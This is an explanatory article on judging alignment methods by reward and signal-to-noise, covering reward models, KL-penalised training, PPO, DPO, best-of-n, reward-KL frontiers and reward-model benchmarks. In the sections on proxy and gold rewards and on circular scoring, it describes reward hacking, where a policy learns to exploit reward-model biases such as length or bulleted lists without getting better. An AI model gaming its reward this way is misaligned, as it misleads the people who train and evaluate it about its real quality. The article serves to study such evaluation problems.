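# Reward and signal-to-noise as evidence that one alignment method is better than another

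## How preferences become a reward, and what the number means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of techniques for adjusting a language model according to which of its answers people prefer. It suits goals that are hard to write down as a rule, such as tact, because most people can still say which of two replies they like better. Researchers used the idea on Atari games before text, and it became widely known when OpenAI named it as the training method behind ChatGPT. Laboratories now run it as one stage of post-training, the work they do on a model after it has learned to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes that stage as largely about style and about preferences that are hard to quantify.

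Researchers who propose a new way to do this training need evidence that it beats the older ones. Very often, the evidence is that a second model, trained to imitate human judgement, gives the new method's answers a higher score than the older method's. In other papers, the evidence is that the training signal is less noisy. How strong either kind of evidence is depends on how the scores are produced.

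### From one label to a score

A language model writes two responses to the prompt "My landlord is keeping my deposit. What can I do?" Response A explains how to ask for an itemised list of deductions and what to do if the landlord doesn't reply. Response B recommends a lawyer and says little else. A person reads both and picks A. The prompt, the two responses and the person's choice, called the label, make up one item of preference data.

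OpenAI collected such data for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, so the dataset's 33,000 prompts produced many more than 33,000 comparisons.

The engineers use these pairs to build a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. They usually start from a language model that can already follow instructions. They replace its last layer, which produces probabilities for the next word, with a small one that produces a single number.

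At first that number means nothing. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that suits the ranking of sports teams from their match results, ties it to human judgement. Each competitor has a hidden strength, and the chance that one beats another is its share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is e raised to the power of its score r, the formula becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

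The sigmoid function converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the reward model scores response A at 2.3 and response B at 1.3, the difference is 1, which the sigmoid converts into a 73% predicted chance that a person prefers A. A difference of 2 gives 88%. Each extra point of difference multiplies the odds that A is preferred by e, about 2.7.

Training fits the reward model's predictions to the labels by minimizing a loss. For each pair, the loss is −log sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's choice.

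| Score of preferred response minus score of rejected one | Predicted chance of the choice the person made | Loss on this pair |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

The loss is large when the reward model scores the rejected response above the preferred one. It is almost zero once the model scores the preferred response three points higher, and widening the gap further reduces it very little. The pairs that still change the reward model during training are therefore mostly those it gets wrong or barely gets right.

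Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast two current uses of the formula. In a chatbot arena, where people vote between the answers of two competing models, each model plays many matches, as a sports team does. There, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. In reward modelling, a given response typically appears in only one comparison. To score a new response, the network therefore has to generalise from features of text that go along with winning. Many scoring functions can fit the same labels and still give different scores to responses unlike any the labelers saw, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the inference underdetermined outside the coverage of the data.

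*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several assumptions that the Bradley-Terry formula also makes about people. The formula has no way to record a tie. It assumes that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will prefer A to C, but people do not reliably do so. It also puts every kind of quality on one scale, so a reward model trades safety against helpfulness at a rate nobody set on purpose.

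### A score without a zero

Adding 100 to both scores in the example gives response A 102.3 and response B 101.3. The difference is still 1 and the prediction is still 73%. The loss also depends only on the difference, so both pairs of scores fit the training data equally well. The constant can differ between prompts, provided that labelers only compared answers to the same prompt. A reward model could add 100 to the score of every answer about landlords and subtract 50 from the score of every answer about cooking, and it would fit the labels just as well.

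*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states this as two lemmas. The first is that two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same preferences. The second is that they lead to the same best policy (the policy is the language model under training), because the difference shifts every policy's expected reward by the same amount and so does not change their order.

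A reward of 4 is not good or bad in itself. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading a single score as the probability that a response is correct, and says that getting such a probability takes a separate calibration step. Some teams set the zero point by convention. OpenAI's researchers, for example, shifted their scores so that answers written by the labelers averaged 0. A positive score then means that the reward model scored an answer above the labelers' average, which is useful but comes from the shift rather than the preference data.

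One reward model can still compare two policies on the same set of prompts. If one policy's responses average 4.1 and the other's 3.6, the constants cancel, and the gap of 0.5 means that the reward model scores the first policy's responses higher on average. But the average gap doesn't determine how often people would choose the first policy's answers. The formula gives 62% if the gap is 0.5 on every prompt. If the first policy instead scores 5 points higher on half of the prompts and 4 points lower on the other half, the average gap is still 0.5, but the formula gives only about 51%.

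A score of 7 from one reward model can't be compared with a 2 from another, because each model has its own arbitrary zero. The gaps between scores are also hard to compare across models, because they depend partly on how consistent the labelers were. If labelers pick the better of two responses 90% of the time, the gap between the two scores is about 2.2 points, but if hastier labelers pick it 60% of the time, the gap for the same pair is about 0.4.

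Sun and colleagues go further and argue that for many purposes only the order of the scores matters. Someone who samples several responses and keeps the highest-scoring one will keep the same one after any transformation that preserves the order. This holds for sampling but not for every use of a reward model, because the usual training objective weighs the size of the gaps between scores against another term.

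### Reward minus drift

Once there is a reward model, the obvious next step is to train the policy to score as high as possible. In practice researchers add a brake. The standard objective is to maximise:

expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The reference model is the policy as it was before preference training, and KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it. To calculate it, researchers sample many responses from the policy, divide each response's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is in nats if the logarithms are natural, and it is zero if the two models behave identically. If the reference model chose evenly among a thousand replies to a prompt and the policy now always gives the same one of them, the KL divergence on that prompt is about 6.9 nats.

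The number β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of drift. With β at 0.1, a policy that gains half a point of reward by drifting 4 more nats comes out slightly ahead (0.5 − 0.4), and one that drifts 6 more nats for the same gain comes out behind (0.5 − 0.6). Rafailov and colleagues write that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. OpenAI's researchers added it to InstructGPT's training to counter overoptimization, in which further training raises the reward model's score but lowers the quality that the score is meant to measure. Lambert observes, however, that many teams now switch the penalty off when they train reasoning models with rewards for answers that a program can check.

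In theory, the objective has an exact solution. The best policy's probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model was equally likely to give response A or response B, and A scores one point higher. With β at 1, the best policy gives A in 73% of the cases where it gives either response. With β at 0.1, it gives A in more than 99.99% of them. The best policy therefore depends on the size of the gaps between scores, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

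Nobody can compute this solution directly for a real language model, since it would mean scoring every possible response. Alignment methods approximate it, or produce something similar with less computation.

**PPO** (Proximal Policy Optimization) works by trial and error. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program subtracts the penalty for drift. Another network, the value function, predicts how much reward to expect at each point in the response. The update makes tokens (the word fragments the model writes one at a time) more likely where the outcome is better than predicted and less likely where it is worse. PPO also limits each update. Once a token has become more likely by a set margin, making it even more likely no longer improves the objective, so the same batch cannot push it further. Group Relative Policy Optimization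 (GRPO), a popular variant, drops the value function and compares each response with the others the policy wrote for the same prompt.

**DPO** (Direct Preference Optimization) skips both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the policy. The reward of a response is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two rewards. DPO is therefore possible for the same reason that reward scores are awkward to read, which is that their zero point is arbitrary. The resulting loss trains the policy directly on the original pairs. For example, with β at 0.1, a policy that has doubled the probability of response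 A and halved that of response B, relative to the reference model, has an implicit reward gap of 0.14 points. This corresponds to a predicted preference of 53% for A, and further training continues to widen the gap.

**Best-of-n sampling** changes no parameters. The model writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied this method to summaries and described the result as a mildly optimized policy that requires no training. The paper calculated the policy's drift with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.6 nats for the best of 4, 1.8 for the best of 16 and 3.2 for the best of 64. The choice of n controls the drift in place of β, and a high n takes a lot of compute because the model must write n responses for every answer.

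These differences matter when comparing methods by reward. PPO and best-of-n both optimize for the score of a separate reward model. DPO has only its implicit one, so the comparison needs a reward model from elsewhere. If that is the model PPO trained on, the comparison favors PPO, which was optimized to score well on it. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out another advantage of a separate reward model in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*: researchers can evaluate it in isolation, before any policy depends on it.

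### Proxy, gold and what people want

The proxy reward is the score that a method optimizes. It stands in for human judgement and will differ from it in some cases. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the general problem, known as reward hacking. A reward signal often reinforces behaviour that usually accompanies success but has no value in itself, so a system in training can learn to earn the reward without succeeding. Length is a familiar example in language models. Longer answers are more likely to contain what the labeler was looking for, so reward models tend to score them higher, and a policy can learn to write long answers.

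To measure how far the proxy goes wrong, researchers need something to compare it with, and asking people to judge every response from every policy is expensive. Many experiments therefore use a gold reward, usually the score from a larger reward model, and treat it as the truth. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for example, replaces human feedback with a gold reward model and judges each method by the gold score its policy reaches. A further experiment in the paper uses GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as the source of feedback instead. This kind of setup lets researchers watch the proxy and gold rewards diverge during training, which is close to impossible with human labels alone.

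But a gold reward is the standard only because researchers treat it as one. It comes from a neural network, normally one also trained on preference data, so its zero point is arbitrary and it has systematic errors of its own. Agreement with it shows only that a method scores well under the gold model.

Even human labels are an imperfect measure of what people want. OpenAI's InstructGPT team noted that its labelers had not written most of the prompts, and so could misread what a user intended. The team also changed what it asked labelers to prioritize. During training, they put helpfulness to the user first, even where a request might be harmful. In the final evaluations, the team asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because that was what it cared about. A reward model trained on the first set of labels could predict them perfectly and still predict the second set poorly.

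### Signal and noise

The other kind of evidence is the signal-to-noise ratio, an engineering term for the size of the thing one wants to detect divided by the size of the random variation that obscures it. A bathroom scale whose readings vary by 100 grams is accurate enough to weigh a person but not a letter. Papers on preference training apply the idea to preference labels, training gradients and comparisons between models, and these three uses are largely unrelated.

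With labels, the signal is the real difference in quality between two responses, and the noise is whatever makes labelers pick the worse one. Sun and colleagues assume that the chance of a correct label rises from 50% towards 100% as the true gap widens, so close pairs give the noisiest labels. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, each labeler would have chosen the more popular response in about 84% of cases, which corresponds to a gap of 1.6 points under the Bradley-Terry model. In practice, some pairs are obvious and others are close to a coin toss.

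A gradient is the direction and size of one training update. PPO estimates it from a limited number of sampled responses, so another sample would give a somewhat different update. The gradient signal-to-noise ratio is the size of the true update relative to the random error in that estimate. It differs from reward variance, which is how widely a reward model's scores spread over the responses a policy is likely to produce.

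The evaluation signal-to-noise ratio for finished models compares the spread of scores between models with the random variation in a single model's score. If two methods average 4.1 and 3.6, but repeating the same training run with another random seed can move an average by 0.4, the 0.5 gap is weak evidence that one method is better.

One signal-to-noise ratio can improve without the others improving. For example, cleaner labels may produce a better reward model, but they don't make a comparison based on too few prompts more reliable. A claim of "better signal-to-noise" therefore gives readers very little information unless they know which ratio improved.

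### The claim

The inference at issue is that method A aligns better than method B because it reached a higher reward. *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023), a survey of the field, states the premise without qualification: "the higher rewards mean the output better aligns with human preference". Researchers rely on it for small decisions as well as headline results. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's team used the reward model's score to choose which version of its supervised model to keep. The team also used that score to pick the winner when two of the researchers competed to write the best introductory prompt for the older GPT-3.

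Papers that propose a method often offer more than one kind of evidence. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), for instance, compares its new method with PPO by how much reward each obtained for a given amount of drift from the reference model, and then by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge (here another language model) preferred one method's response. Researchers disagree about which kind of evidence should count most. Some accept a higher reward as evidence of a better method, as long as both policies have drifted equally far from the reference model. Others first want the reward model to pass a test like the one Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) gave to more than 100 reward models in *RewardBench 2*. Others care most about the strength of the training signal, arguing that a policy learns little even from an accurate reward model if the scores barely separate the policy's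 responses. Some count only results from outside the reward model, such as independent judges' verdicts and how the trained model behaves in use.

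## The view that higher reward at equal drift shows a better method

An alignment method is a procedure for optimizing an objective, which researchers usually define in advance as reward minus a penalty for drift from the reference model. The case for judging methods by reward is that if two methods pursue the same objective, the better one achieves more of it. Whether the reward model captures what people want is a separate question. A team that finds a fault in its reward model can train a new one, but it will still want the method that best optimizes whichever reward model it uses. A vote by human judges can't isolate the optimizer in this way, because a bad answer may come from a poor reward model or from poor optimization, and the vote would be the same either way.

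Reward alone isn't enough to show that a method is better, because a policy can usually gain more of it by moving further from the reference model. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) warns that a high reward may come at the expense of an unreasonably large KL divergence. Researchers use drift as a proxy for damage to the model's abilities. The reference model can already write and follow instructions, and a policy that stays close to it probably still can. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) call it customary to compare methods by plotting reward or win rate against KL divergence. The practice was still current in 2026, when Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues wrote in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the field typically measures progress by "higher expected reward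 for a fixed KL divergence budget".

### Reading a reward-KL frontier

The plot has KL divergence on the horizontal axis and average reward on the vertical one. Researchers use a method to train several policies with different penalties for drift, or save the policy at intervals during one run, and plot each policy as a point. The upper edge of a method's points is its reward-KL frontier, which shows the most reward it obtained at each level of drift.

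Suppose method A reaches a reward of 3.0 at a KL of 5 nats and method B reaches 3.4 at 20 nats. These two points don't show which method is better, because B might have scored only 2.5 at 5 nats. With the full curves, a reader can compare the methods at any KL. If A's curve is higher everywhere, A is the better optimizer of this reward. If the curves cross at 8 nats, which method is better depends on how much drift the user will accept.

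*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that when Anthropic's researchers trained policies with PPO, reward rose roughly in a straight line with the square root of KL. A run that gained 1 point in its first 4 nats would reach 2 points at about 16 nats. Their explanation is that a small change to a policy alters the reward in proportion to the change, since nobody had optimized the starting policy for reward, while KL grows with the square of the change. Later gains therefore require more drift than earlier gains of the same size, and a method can reach a higher reward just by training for longer.

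The square-root rule is an approximation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that the best possible policy for a given β gains exactly this much reward on a prompt:

β × [KL(policy ‖ reference model) + KL(reference model ‖ policy)]

In the earlier landlord question, one answer scored a point higher, and with β at 1, the best policy gave it 73% of the time instead of 50%. If those are the only two answers, the average reward rises by 0.23 points. The KL divergence is 0.11 nats in one direction and 0.12 in the other, for a total of 0.23. For small drifts like this one, the formula reduces to the square-root rule. The gap between the two divergences widens as the drift grows.

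This result lets researchers draw the best achievable frontier before training. The best policy only reweights the reference model's responses, so they can sample those responses, score them and take a weighted average of the scores. The Apple team used 10,000 responses per prompt and found that about 1,000 were enough, although estimates for a very low β converge more slowly.

### An experiment with a known goal

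The original DPO paper used a frontier in an experiment with a known goal. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2 large, a small language model, to write positive continuations of film reviews from their first two to eight tokens. An existing sentiment classifier scored how positive each continuation was. This score was the true goal by definition, so it didn't have to match human taste.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on film reviews. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and ranked them with the classifier, which gave six pairs per opening, or 150,000 in total. They trained DPO directly on these pairs and PPO with a reward model fitted to them. In further runs, they used the classifier as PPO's reward, so that errors in a learned reward model couldn't lower its performance. Across all 22 training runs, they varied β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and the target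 KL from 3 to 12 nats for PPO. Every 100 steps, they measured each policy's classifier score and KL on test prompts.

DPO had the highest reward at every level of KL, even against the PPO runs that used the classifier. That comparison is the most informative part of the experiment because those PPO runs had direct access to the goal, while DPO had only pairwise labels. The PPO runs used no learned reward model, so their lower reward came from the optimization.

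The experiment supports a narrower claim than "DPO is better than PPO", because it covers one simple goal, one small model and one team's PPO settings. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, cites later studies in which PPO matched or beat DPO on difficult tasks, given careful tuning and fresh samples from the policy. There is also a theoretical reason to expect the ranking to change. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) compares how far each approach falls short of the best true reward, assuming perfect optimization and simple mathematical forms for the reward and the policy. The error from limited data shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons when there is a separate reward model, and with the number itself under DPO, so four times as much data would halve the first error and quarter the second. However, DPO's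 error also grows as β falls. Which approach does better therefore depends on the amount of data, β and the complexity of the reward and the policy.

Rafailov and colleagues used the frontier only for film reviews. For summaries and dialogue, where nobody has the true reward function, they used win rates judged by GPT-4.

### The best-of-n baseline

Best-of-n sampling is a useful baseline because it involves no training that could go wrong. Its drift is log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive this, if the reference model's possible responses are spread evenly along a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), a single response has density 1 everywhere, and the best of n responses has density n × u^(n−1) at position u. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the second density to the first, which works out to the formula. For n = 16, it gives 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats.

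Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-16 almost always returns the better one, and the true KL divergence is about 0.69 nats. The true divergence can't exceed log 2 for any n, but the formula keeps rising as n grows. The formula is accurate when the model rarely writes the same response twice, as with long free text, and too high when there are only a few distinct answers. An overestimate shifts best-of-n to the right on the plot, which makes this baseline look weaker than it is.

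Even so, best-of-n is hard to beat. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared best-of-n, PPO and GRPO on summarizing posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and on replying safely to harmful prompts with a 7-billion-parameter one. They searched extensively for good PPO and GRPO settings and tried values of n up to 10,000. Best-of-n's gain in reward came close to the theoretical limit at every level of KL, while PPO and GRPO obtained only a fraction of that gain.

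The number of responses that best-of-n must generate grows exponentially with KL. By the formula, reaching 12 nats, the highest PPO target that Rafailov and colleagues set, would take about 440,000 responses for each one the user sees. Trained methods can still be worth using when they fall below best-of-n on the plot, because most of their computation happens once, during training.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

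A difference in reward is evidence about two methods only if nothing else explains it. The same reward model should score both policies, since reward models have different zeros and scales, and it should score them on the same test prompts, which neither method should have trained on. Both policies should also start from the same reference model. A policy that starts from a better model has a higher reward before it drifts at all, and distances from different starting points aren't comparable.

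Two training runs with the same β can end at different KLs. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) compared PPO on a raw reward with PPO on a transformed reward that levels off once a response is good enough. The policy had less to gain from further drift under the transformed reward, so the researchers had to weaken the KL penalty by lowering β to reach the same KL.

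Papers also measure KL in different ways. Rafailov and colleagues sum it over the tokens of a response, so 200 tokens at 0.05 nats each count as 10 nats, whereas a per-token average would be 0.05. KL also depends on the direction in which it is measured. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives bounds for best-of-n in both directions. For n = 16, KL(policy ‖ reference model) is at most 1.84 nats, but the bound on KL(reference model ‖ policy) is 12.2 nats.

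Readers comparing methods at equal drift should check what the plot's horizontal axis measures. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) proposes DAR, varies β on three datasets and reports that DAR gets more reward with less KL divergence than rival methods. But DAR penalizes drift from both the reference model and the current policy, and the paper plots DAR's reward against a blend of the two KL divergences. Since each update normally stays close to the current policy, the blend is probably smaller than DAR's drift from the reference model alone. DAR's points may therefore be too far left, so the plot doesn't establish that DAR earns more reward at equal drift.

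Some researchers doubt that KL is a fair basis for comparing different kinds of method. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that PPO drifted much further than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization. They point out that some changes to a policy add KL without affecting reward, and that a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially. Defenders of comparing methods at equal KL can reply that needless drift is a fault in an optimizer. That reply holds only if drift weakens some of the model's abilities, which a team can check by running ordinary capability tests on both policies.

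Compute and tuning effort also need to match. Some methods use extra compute in training and others use it with every answer, so a fair comparison needs to make clear which compute is included. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* found very similar frontiers for its new method and PPO on held-out prompts, and the differences seemed mostly due to random variation between runs. The settings were defaults that earlier work had optimized for PPO, so the tie is mildly encouraging for the new method. A win for a tuned new method over an untuned PPO would be much weaker evidence.

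Even the sweep used to draw a frontier can be misleading. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) observes that in most DPO variants a lower β also makes the training updates smaller. A run with low β may stay near the reference model because it has barely trained, despite its weak penalty for drift.

### Circular scoring

Suppose a reward model adds 0.3 points to any answer with a bulleted list, whatever its quality. A policy trained with PPO against that model learns to write lists. A DPO policy trained on the same labels as the reward model learns to write lists only as far as the labels favour them. If researchers score both policies with that reward model, the PPO policy can gain up to 0.3 points per answer without being any better. Best-of-n has the same advantage when the scoring model also selects its responses.

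Comparing methods by reward is unfair when only some of them could optimize the reward used for scoring. Monteiro Paes and colleagues scored PPO, GRPO and best-of-n on the reward that all three had optimized, which fairly tests how well each method optimizes it. They left DPO out because it has no explicit reward model. In the film-review experiment, the PPO runs that used the scoring classifier had an advantage, but DPO still did better, so access to the classifier can't explain its result.

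The scoring model can still be wrong even if the methods have equal access to it. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL without measurably raising the gold reward.

A common safeguard is a held-out reward model, which neither method has trained on. Anthropic's researchers split their preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They optimized policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores agreed closely at first, but later the held-out model's scores were lower. Some of the reward had come from peculiarities of the training model, like the bonus for lists, that the held-out model didn't share.

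A held-out model can't reveal errors that it shares with the model used for training. If the labelers overrated long answers, both halves of the data contain that bias. The Anthropic team called its experiments inconclusive because the two models might fail in related ways. Averaging several reward models has the same limit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that adding models to the average brings the policy's true reward closer to the ideal, but they assumed that the models' errors cancel out. A held-out model is also no longer independent once a team uses it to choose settings or decide when to stop training.

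### DPO's implicit reward

DPO trains no separate reward model, but its training logs can still show a reward. The code published by Rafailov and colleagues returns a quantity named "rewards" alongside the loss. This is DPO's implicit reward, which equals β times the change in a response's log-probability since training began. The margin is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's, and a rise in it is easy to mistake for better answers.

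Suppose that β is 0.1 and that both responses become less likely during training:

| | Change in log-probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | −5 nats | −0.5 |
| Rejected response | −15 nats | −1.5 |
| Margin (preferred minus rejected) | +10 nats | +1.0 |

The margin has risen from 0, when the policy and the reference model were identical, to 1.0. The predicted chance of the labeler's choice has gone from 50% to 73%, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31. Yet the policy is now about 150 times less likely to write the preferred response than before training, and the margin rose only because the probability of the rejected response fell by an even larger factor.

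The lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair, which may be better than both or much worse. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) describe this fall in both probabilities, known as likelihood displacement, as common. When they trained on a single pair, the preferred response became more likely, but when they trained on many pairs at once, many of the preferred responses became less likely. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between responses, which cause an update for one response to change the probability of others.

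The implicit reward also doesn't measure a policy against an independent standard. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) explain in *PoEM* that it is, apart from a constant for each prompt, the reward for which the trained policy would be exactly optimal. Even a badly trained policy is therefore optimal by its own implicit reward. As *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes for a related method, the implicit reward also changes as the policy trains, so a rising curve doesn't track progress on a fixed score.

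Plotting the implicit reward against KL divergence would be uninformative because the two are proportional. The implicit reward is β times the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, so its average over the policy's own responses is exactly β times the KL divergence from the reference model. With β at 0.1, a policy that has drifted 20 nats has an average implicit reward of 2, whether its answers are good or bad.

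## The view that the reward model must be tested first

Some researchers think a reward model must pass a test before its scores count as evidence about an alignment method. They consider this the most important step, and comparing methods by their reward-KL frontiers skips it. A reward is only a prediction of which answer people would choose. If the reward model picks the better of two answers no more often than chance, half a point more reward at the same KL divergence shows only that one method was better at raising a number unrelated to quality.

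Testing the reward model first is also practical. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) write that the ultimate test of a reward model is the quality of the language model trained with it, but that running this test every time is prohibitively expensive. Malik and colleagues' benchmark takes about 8 minutes to run on a typical 8-billion-parameter reward model. Testing early also makes failures easier to trace. If a policy turns out badly even though its reward model tested well, the team has more reason to suspect the optimizer.

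Malik and colleagues say that good preference training requires a reward model with high accuracy, but that high accuracy doesn't guarantee good training. Researchers still dispute how well a reward model's benchmark scores predict how well the trained policy performs.

### Accuracy and the first benchmark

Reward model accuracy is the share of labelled comparisons in which the reward model scores the better response higher. A reward model that agrees with the label on 870 of 1,000 pairs has an accuracy of 87%, and guessing would give 50%. Accuracy depends only on the order of scores within a prompt, so the arbitrary zero point of the scores doesn't affect it. The accuracies of two reward models can therefore be compared even when their scores can't, as long as both are tested on the same responses.

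Teams can each measure accuracy on a held-out part of their own preference data, but their figures then come from different pairs, some perhaps much easier than others. *RewardBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI launched in March 2024, gave every team the same pairs. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, in four categories: chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. For many pairs, the researchers made sure that the reason for the preference was subtle but verifiable, such as a bug in a program. Three of the initial top five models were chatbots trained with DPO, which the researchers scored by their implicit rewards. Using the implicit reward this way is fair because the labels come from outside the model.

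RewardBench is now mainly of historical interest. In one chat subset, the chosen responses averaged about 2,280 characters and the rejected ones about 650, so a reward model that simply favored longer responses would have done well there. In some of the harder subsets, though, the longer response is usually the wrong one. The prompts also came largely from existing evaluations. The maintainers have frozen the leaderboard and warned that many of the top models had trained on contaminated data, and the Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench* page lists the benchmark as saturated.

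### One right answer among four

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had typed to a chatbot, and they checked the prompts for overlap with twenty common evaluations. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one correct response and three wrong ones. The reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct response highest, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

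Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Part of that drop may come from the format, because a model must now score the correct response above three others instead of one. A model that gets 90% of pairwise comparisons right would get three independent comparisons all right only 73% of the time. The three comparisons for a prompt share a correct response, so they aren't independent and the real effect is smaller, but 75% on RewardBench 2 is still a better result than 75% on pairs.

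The table gives three of the paper's results, in per cent. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a dedicated 8-billion-parameter reward model. LMUnit is a 72-billion-parameter language model that Contextual AI trained to judge responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general-purpose Google model from 2025.

| Domain | Prompts | What the correct response does | Skywork-Reward-V2 | LMUnit | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
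| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | 84.6 | 87.2 | 75.5 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 | 54.4 | 61.9 |
| Math | 183 | Reaches the right answer | 77.6 | 72.7 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 450 | Handles a risky request properly | 96.7 | 91.3 | 88.1 |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question that the user asked | 98.4 | 96.8 | 80.5 |
| Ties | 102 | Is one of several right answers | 81.2 | 90.1 | 81.1 |
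| Average | 1,865 | | 84.1 | 82.1 | 79.5 |

The average hides large differences between domains. Skywork-Reward-V2 leads overall but is 12 points behind Gemini on math, so a team training a mathematics tutor could reasonably choose the lower-ranked model. Training data can cause similar trade-offs. Malik and colleagues trained two reward models from the same starting model on different preference datasets. Their averages differed by only 3 points (63.5 and 66.7), but the first scored 74 on factuality and 71 on focus, while the second scored 63 and 94. The average also gives every domain the same weight, so each of the 102 Ties prompts counts almost five times as much as a Focus prompt.

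The top score had moved little by June 2026. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.0 for its own system, against 84.1 for Skywork-Reward-V2. In the Skill-RM system, a language model looks up criteria and runs checks before it judges. Both scores are the team's own figures, not entries on the official leaderboard. A Stanford database, which has results for 188 models on the benchmark by Malik and colleagues, doesn't list the benchmark as saturated.

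Two methods with nearly equal average scores can have opposite strengths. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a method that learns written grading criteria beat Skywork's reward model by 81.9 to 64.1 on precise instruction following but lost by 72.4 to 96.7 on safety, for which Skywork had a dedicated training set.

Published averages aren't always comparable either. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain and sets aside 100 prompts from each of the others to develop its method, which leaves 60 of the 160 precise-instruction prompts for the test. Omitting Ties alone would raise Skywork-Reward-V2's average in the table from 84.1 to 84.7 and lower LMUnit's from 82.1 to 80.5, widening Skywork-Reward-V2's lead from 2.0 to 4.2 points.

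### Human votes and best-of-K curves

RewardBench 2 is designed to focus on right and wrong answers, so it gives little information about how well reward models predict which of two acceptable answers people prefer. Most reward models are supposed to predict this. Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), tests it with 16,038 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a voting website that hides the models' names. The votes come from 6,120 people, and they cover prompts in more than 121 languages and answers from 20 strong models. Accuracy is the share of votes, excluding ties, that the reward model predicts correctly. The best dedicated reward model, Athene-RM-70B, reached 66.6%, and an ensemble of language-model judges reached 68.6%.

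The other part of PPE contains 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 responses from a single model, which a program can mark as correct or incorrect. The researchers discarded prompts that the model almost always or almost never got right. The 32 responses tend to be similar in style because they come from one model, and their mistakes are the model's own. In RewardBench 2, by contrast, many of the wrong answers come from models that the researchers told to make an error or gave a slightly different question. Malik and colleagues found that, in the factuality domain, reward models spotted these induced errors more easily than natural ones.

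With 32 responses per prompt, Frick and colleagues could also simulate best-of-n sampling. They draw K responses at random, select the one the reward model scores highest, and record whether it is correct. They repeat this and average the results for each K from 1 to 32, which gives a best-of-K curve.

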